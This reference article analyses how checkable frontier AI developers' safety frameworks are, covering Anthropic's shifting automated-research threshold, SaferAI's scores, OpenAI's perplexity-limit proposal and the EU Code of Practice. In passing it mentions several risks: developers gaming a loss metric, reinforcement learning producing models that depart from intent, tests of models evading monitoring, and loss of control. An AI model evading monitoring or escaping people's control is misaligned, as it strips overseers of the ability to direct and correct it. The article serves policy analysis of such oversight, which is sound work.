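# External auditing and regulatory pressure toward checkable rules in frontier AI safety policies

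## Safety frameworks and what makes a commitment checkable

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits the catastrophic risks those models could create. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers began writing these policies voluntarily in 2023. Since then the European Union and California have written them into law, and regulators, auditors and campaign groups have begun asking whether the companies do what they promised.

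Nobody can tell whether a company has kept a safety commitment unless the commitment is precise enough. An outsider with the right records can check whether a company paused training after a model passed a named test, but not whether it took "appropriate" measures against a "severe" risk, because the company decides what both words mean. Outside pressure could lead developers to write more precise commitments, but it could also lead them to promise less.

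### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine elements that recur across the industry. In simplified form, a framework covers risks, thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and governance.

The risks are mostly biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, the developer describes a plausible path from a model's abilities to large-scale harm, such as a novice making a pathogen by following a chatbot's advice. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stated safeguards, and runs tests, called evaluations, to see whether a model has reached it. The safeguards include security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model,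 which a thief could copy and run) and measures at release, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Governance covers who decides, who oversees the decision, and how the company may change the framework.

All twelve companies describe safeguards at release, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

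Developers could also set limits on risk itself, not only on capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly define how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled. Outsiders would probably find them harder to check, because estimating such a probability requires assumptions about how criminals behave, while a capability threshold can be based on a test score.

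### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September of that year and addressed catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safeguards for their level. The company defined only ASL-2, which covered its existing models, and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

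A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a very similar approach as good practice for the industry. Companies would set thresholds in advance, specify mitigations for each one, and be ready to pause if those mitigations were not in place.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The text states that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be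 able to assess this. Signatories agree to take the results of independent evaluators into account "as appropriate", and may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

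### If this capability, then this safeguard

The core of a typical framework is a conditional promise. For example, a company might promise that if a model can talk a beginner through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model until a filter reliably blocks such conversations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, sets out a stricter version that measures both the risk and the safeguards. When an indicator of risk reaches a stated level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must also reach a stated level. If the developer cannot achieve this, it pauses.

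Anthropic's first policy committed the company to testing its models every three months and each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin of effective compute between the tests' warning threshold and the level of concern. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that fell just short of the threshold at one test would still be below the level of concern at the next. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

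Anthropic's ASL-3 triggers varied in how precisely they were worded. For autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, ASL-3 began at a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. For misuse, it began where access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already get from search engines and textbooks. Two people reading the same test log would agree on whether a model had reached 50%, but they could easily disagree on whether an increase in risk was substantial. Even the numerical trigger could be changed. If Anthropic decided during the pause that the test had been overly conservative, it could write a new one, provided it updated the policy before training resumed.

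### Rules, standards and open texture

Legal scholars' distinction between rules and standards fits this difference well. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule because the legislature fixes its content in advance, and a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves the court to decide what counts as unreasonable when it applies the ban to a particular case.

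Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to settle the hard questions beforehand. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the adjudicator who has to judge what they did. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. He treated a law's level of detail as a separate question, so even a fifty-page policy can consist almost entirely of standards.

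The cost argument leads to a different conclusion for a voluntary company policy. In ordinary law, someone other than the driver makes the final decision about what "unreasonable" means. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards writes the standard, acts under it and then judges its own compliance. Drafting the promise takes the developer little effort, and whoever later tries to check it has to work out what it meant.

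Careful drafting cannot remove the problem altogether. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), held that all general rules have an "open texture" because people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want done about an unforeseen case until it turns up. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers a motor car, but the people who wrote it never decided about a child's electric toy car. Lon Fuller thought the problem extended to seemingly plain cases. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts his counterexample of a working truck that serves as a war memorial. Fuller argued that one could not tell whether the ban covered the truck without asking what the ban was for.

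Frontier AI is a hard case on Hart's account because developers are writing thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown. Anthropic conceded this in 2023 when it compared its scheme to building an airplane in flight. This difficulty is a serious argument for discretionary wording, meaning terms such as "appropriate", "severe" or "may consider" that leave the decision to the developer. A number chosen before anyone understands the ability may measure the wrong thing, and a company that has committed to that number must then keep using a bad test.

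### Sorting the terms of a clause

Rules as Code, a movement among officials, legislative drafters and programmers, offers a practical way to see where a text leaves discretion. *Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an introduction written for the OECD, describes its central proposal that governments publish an official version of their rules that computers can process, alongside the version that people read. The name comes from New Zealand's Better Rules team. The research project COHUBICOL points out that there is still no settled agreement on what the name covers.

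Most experiments so far have used prescriptive rules, such as those on who qualifies for a benefit and how much they get. Mohun and Roberts explain that such rules leave little discretion and are easy to write as IF-THEN statements, and that using them avoids the need to code rules that require subjective, and therefore human, interpretation. *Rules as Code: Seven Levels of Digitisation* gives a limit of 2.5 storeys, each no more than 8 metres high, as an example of a rule suitable for code, and the maxim that "equity must come with clean hands", under which a court may refuse help to a party that has itself behaved badly, as an example of one that is unsuitable.

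Many provisions mix the two. A group of legislative drafters, writing in the Law School Policy Review's blog symposium on "Rules as Code" (2025), want coded versions of all legislation, including laws that call for human judgement, but they would code only the logical structure. Suppose a law grants a licence to anyone who is over 18, has passed an exam and is of good character. A program can look up the age and the exam result, but at "good character" it has to prompt an official for an answer before it can continue. Anyone reading the code can see where the law requires judgement and who exercises it.

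The same sorting works for a company policy because its central clauses also impose a duty when certain conditions hold. It can be done without writing a program, by going through a clause term by term and separating what evidence can settle from what requires someone's decision. A public official makes that decision in the licence example, but in a safety framework the developer usually does, so outsiders have to take the developer's word on each discretionary term.

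### Four tests

Precise wording is of little use to an outsider who never sees the test results, or who finds that the company has rewritten the clause in the meantime. In this reference, a checkable commitment is one on which an outsider, given specified evidence, could say whether the developer kept it without relying on the developer's own judgement. That is a working definition, and it breaks down into four tests:

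1. The trigger is determinate: competent people with the same evidence would agree on whether the condition has occurred.
2. The duty is determinate: they would also agree on what the developer then has to do.
3. An outsider can get the evidence needed to settle both points.
4. The developer cannot change the text unnoticed before the check.

Here is an invented clause that passes.

> If a model correctly answers 60 or more of the 100 questions in Laboratory X's virology test, the company will not offer it to customers until the company's filter has stopped at least 990 of the laboratory's 1,000 dangerous requests. Laboratory X will run both tests before any release and publish the scores within 14 days. The company will announce any change to this clause 30 days before it takes effect and will keep earlier versions online.

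The trigger is a count of right answers, and the duty is to keep the model from customers until a second count reaches 990. To check compliance, an outsider needs only the two scores, which the laboratory publishes, and the date the company began selling the model. Because of the notice period and the archive, the company would have to weaken the requirement in public. Some wording is still open to interpretation, such as whether users of a free preview are "customers", but a dispute about that would be narrow and visible. Passing the four tests makes a promise checkable but doesn't guarantee that it protects anybody. A model might become dangerous at 40 right answers, or the laboratory's 1,000 requests might look nothing like what a real attacker would type.

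Now a clause that fails:

> If a model shows significant biological capabilities, the company may consider additional safeguards as appropriate. The company will review this policy from time to time.

It is hard to think of any conduct that would breach this clause. The company decides what "significant" means, so there is no definite trigger. "May consider" creates no duty, so a company that did nothing would still have kept its word. The clause requires no evidence, and any record of the company's considering would sit in its own files. The company also undertakes only to review the policy from time to time, so it could replace the text at any time without telling anyone.

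Real clauses tend to fall between these two, and access to the evidence can depend on who is checking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Keeping such a list private has an obvious security reason, but it meant that a journalist, unlike those organisations, could not check a decision against it.

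The Seoul signatories agreed to explain changes to their safety frameworks publicly, and Anthropic's first policy required board approval and a note in the document before an update took effect. Stelling and colleagues explain that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened promise.

### Who is pressing for checkable commitments

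Developers have a stake in whether their models are found to exceed the thresholds they set. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It concludes that external actors should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them.

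Regulators need wording definite enough to enforce. The main ones are the European Commission's AI Office, under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Californian authorities, under the state law SB 53. Auditors, who are outsiders with access to non-public information, need criteria to assess a developer's practices against. Public watchdogs such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute work mainly from what developers publish and put pressure on them by grading it.

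## How precisely developers word their policies and thresholds

In SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the companies had committed to. They scored the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI against 65 weighted criteria. They published all 780 scores, each with the relevant passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

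The criteria come from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a practice it leaves out, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

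### What the companies scored

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion.

| Heading | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
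| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Companies fall furthest short of existing good practice in governance, where they could borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking but mostly haven't. The best existing practice is weakest in risk analysis, which covers thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to adopt known governance methods, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, outside pressure should improve governance more than risk analysis, because a regulator can tell a company to copy another company's audit clause but not a measurement that hasn't been invented.

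Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. A complete definition gives both a severity and a probability. OpenAI gave a severity (the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but no probability. xAI set its severity for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Almost any release carries some chance of disaster, so without a probability nobody can tell whether releasing a particular model stayed within the tolerance.

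The team scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company can do well while breaking its promises, or badly despite good unpublished practices. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had promised to share those results. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn marks for a clear capability threshold that it had set far too high. Scoring also takes judgement. The study disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% on a broader set of evidence.

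The 34% total for Anthropic's policy covers both the wording of thresholds and matters such as whether staff can report concerns anonymously, so it does not measure how checkable the policy was. The quotations behind the scores are more useful than the totals for judging precision.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and the team re-scored them. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with a rewrite that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and it had amended the new text four times by July.

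### Five kinds of vague wording

Companies lost marks for roughly five kinds of wording, the most familiar being undefined adjectives. Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". Other frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", where uplift means how much more someone can do with the model than without it. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk, and none scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards at release. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that attempts to trick the model into dangerous answers succeed less than 1% of the time.

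Optional verbs such as "may" let a developer decline to act even when the condition for acting is met. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Leaving the system on would not breach this wording, even if a reader agreed that the risks were both.

Many frameworks put off naming safeguards until the danger arrives. Google DeepMind promised "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for its High capability level without committing to any of them. Security against theft is a partial exception. Amazon named the encryption standards it uses, which an auditor could verify quickly. The best score on security measures was 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards at release. Security teams had decades of shared standards to cite, unlike the people designing filters for chatbots.

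Some companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from a rival could keep Meta's below the threshold. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored had a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because competitors already release comparably risky models. If a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a fixed threshold may put a careful company at a disadvantage while others proceed. But to check a decision to lower safeguards, an outsider would still need to know what every relevant competitor's model can do and how well that competitor guards it.

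Policies can also be vague about who decides. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils, while its successor refers to an "appropriate governance function". Other companies name specific people. Anthropic, for example, gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Naming officials doesn't limit what they can decide, but it lets an auditor know whose records to request.

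Stelling and colleagues accept that some of this flexibility may be sensible while the science is unsettled. They also point out that an auditor who sees what a company actually does can hold it to account even when its public promises are loose. This is a fair point, but the auditor still has to decide what safeguard would have been good enough.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

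Three developers have at some point included a number in their threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI set its threshold at a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, then replaced it with a reference to "historical rates". Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times, which shows how hard it is to settle on an exact trigger.

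According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold first appeared in October 2024 and covered systems that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. A model reached the first level if it could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, and the second if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. The second level required one year's growth to equal two years' growth at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so the trigger was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a single year. Both levels were still in force when SaferAI did its scoring.

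Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the earlier wording with a single working definition. The threshold would be met when the company determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic kept the doubling and the base period but dropped the unit and the 1,000-fold figure, so the definition did not specify how to measure "AI progress". It also depended on what a model "could" do, which is hard to establish before the year has passed.

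Anthropic revised the definition in April and again on 8 July, in version 3.4. Under the July text the company will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things has happened. One is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which two conditions must hold together:

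- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to automated research, and not to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

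A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means, which is easy to misread. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, which is a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the scaleup itself, to 18-fold, would be only about 1.3 years' worth of normal progress.

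The footnote adds that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. On the same figures, if computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could therefore correctly say that it was well short of the threshold.

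| Version | Terms with a number or date | Terms left to Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Two years of growth in effective compute in one, or roughly 1,000-fold; base period 2018–2024 | What counts as fully automating entry-level research; the estimates of effective compute |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress in one; base period 2018–2024 | What counts as progress; what a model "could" do |
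| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double the rate; three model generations; cost within a factor of five | The expected rate; "observe or expect"; "plausible"; "substantially attributable"; whether acceleration will continue |

The July text has more numbers than February's, but it also requires Anthropic to make more judgments. It no longer fixes the comparison by dates that anyone can look up, and relies partly on the rate the company would have expected. But an actual trend in test scores is easier to examine than a hypothetical about one model. Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The earlier wording had left this open. The company conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

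Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed similarly in May. The February version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The May version covers models that a well-resourced team could use to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. As examples, the footnotes give "hundreds" of such specialists and a team with millions of dollars. These figures leave less room for disagreement about what the threshold covers, but they are not exact limits.

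### Applying the four tests

In 2026, informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had met the trigger. Anthropic stated in its August Risk Report, the latest of its recurring published assessments of the overall risk from its models, that it did not believe they had (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed what METR termed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the confidential material, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the models had probably already crossed the threshold. She also quoted Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company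 stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so the estimate does not settle whether the rate had doubled. METR also uses the rate before October 2025 as its baseline, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. Even an exact figure of 2.0 would have left room for argument about which years to count and how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. The policy requires only a "plausible" link to AI, which makes the threshold easier to trigger, but Anthropic decides what is plausible.

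Anthropic's policy defines the duty more loosely than the threshold that triggers it. For a model past the threshold, Anthropic plans measures including ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its own AI development. It also plans to make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. An outsider could check this last goal by comparing the two sets of findings. But Anthropic sets out these plans more fully in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

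The one firm consequence of a model crossing the threshold is that Anthropic must put its Risk Report through a full external review if the report covers that model and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its own officers, board or trust judge whether the redactions are significant. Anthropic also promises to delay development when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Outsiders would struggle to establish whether either of these conditions is met.

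METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its estimate is based on scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one figure. The scores include unreleased models. In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers of the public report therefore have to trust METR on the most important point.

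The policy is strongest on changes to its own text. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and recording the differences, so it cannot change the threshold without disclosing it. But it does not have to give advance notice. The July definition took effect only a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR's review covers.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

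In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed judging models by how well they predict text, a measure that can be stated without adjectives. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he also argues for limits on development that all the leading companies would share.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. To score it, a developer takes text that the model has not trained on and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the loss *L* and the perplexity are:

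$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both measures. Developers often quote the loss and call it log-perplexity.

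On OpenAI's main test set, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He argues that developers should agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

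Hart pointed out that nobody can write a good rule for a case they have not imagined. A limit on perplexity addresses this problem because, unlike a threshold for bioweapons or automated research, it does not require anyone to describe the dangerous ability in advance. It also lasts longer than most benchmarks, which models tend to saturate within a few years.

Pachocki's proposal, however, is unfinished as a commitment. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The condition for going past the limit could be as discretionary as anything in the frameworks. The published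 figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

Comparing losses across companies is even harder, because each company has its own test data and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, so the second looks worse. Dividing by characters instead would fix the token problem, but not the differences in test data. Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is a problem and expects that companies willing to be open can solve it.

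### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, and that stage determines the loss. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This second stage can make the model far more capable and leave the loss where it was. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

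| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the same weakness over a longer period. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness in his proposal, which called for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the objection applies mainly to using loss alone.

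Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer could adjust its training to worsen the loss figure without making the model worse, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. OpenAI's essay describes a similar mismatch that was unintended. GPT-2 and GPT-3 score poorly at predicting code because of what they trained on, and Pachocki calls this a poor proxy for their general abilities. If the official test were made of code, a company could get the same effect deliberately by holding code back until after pretraining.

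A limit on a model's loss could be precise and still be unreliable, because two auditors could agree on the loss to three decimal places even if it no longer tracked what the model can do. Pachocki's evidence that loss has tracked capability for years comes from a period when loss was only a research tool and nobody had a reason to distort it. A binding limit would give every developer a reason to distort it.

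The remaining drawback is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) draws another problem from the exchange, which is that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

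Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He would add benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed at the companies. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research, a quantity Anthropic redefined in both April and July.

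## What the EU Code of Practice requires a safety framework to state

Pachocki and Kaplan discussed limits that companies might agree among themselves. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models already have legal duties to assess and reduce risk. The Code of Practice describes what a safety framework should contain if a company wants to use it to show compliance.

### From the AI Act to the Code

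The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread harm widely. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). Article 55(1) requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

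Article 55 does not specify how much assessment or mitigation is enough, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code that would, and published it on 10 July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) turns the four duties into ten commitments. On 1 August, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the Act (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, 2025). The Code is meant to serve until Europe adopts formal technical standards (Future of Life Institute, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

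Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way would. For companies that follow the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep doing so, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company following the Code is obeying the law. But the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could do everything in it and still have to answer for a breach of Article 55.

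In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still not listed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed either. The Commission's April 2026 list had 28 names. By September, eight of those companies, none of them frontier developers, were no longer listed, and one company had joined.

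The safety chapter applies to only a few of these signatories. Its chairs wrote it assuming that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter also has a gap relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. A model that a company uses solely for its own AI research is outside the Code.

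### Writing the framework and its tiers

A signatory must first write a safety framework, then approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before releasing that model in the EU. The framework must describe how the company will assess and limit risk, when during development it will run lighter tests, who is responsible for which decisions, and whether governments or other outsiders influence those decisions.

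The framework must also set systemic risk tiers, the levels against which the company will judge a model. Measure 4.1 requires tiers that "are defined in terms of model capabilities" and "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of the risk itself, but not in place of capabilities. For each tier, the framework gives a "high-level description" of the safeguards the company would need.

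Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A company can use different criteria for any other systemic risk it identifies if tiers don't suit that risk. The Code's list of four risks widened what frameworks had to cover. Papadatos wrote that when the Code came out, no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

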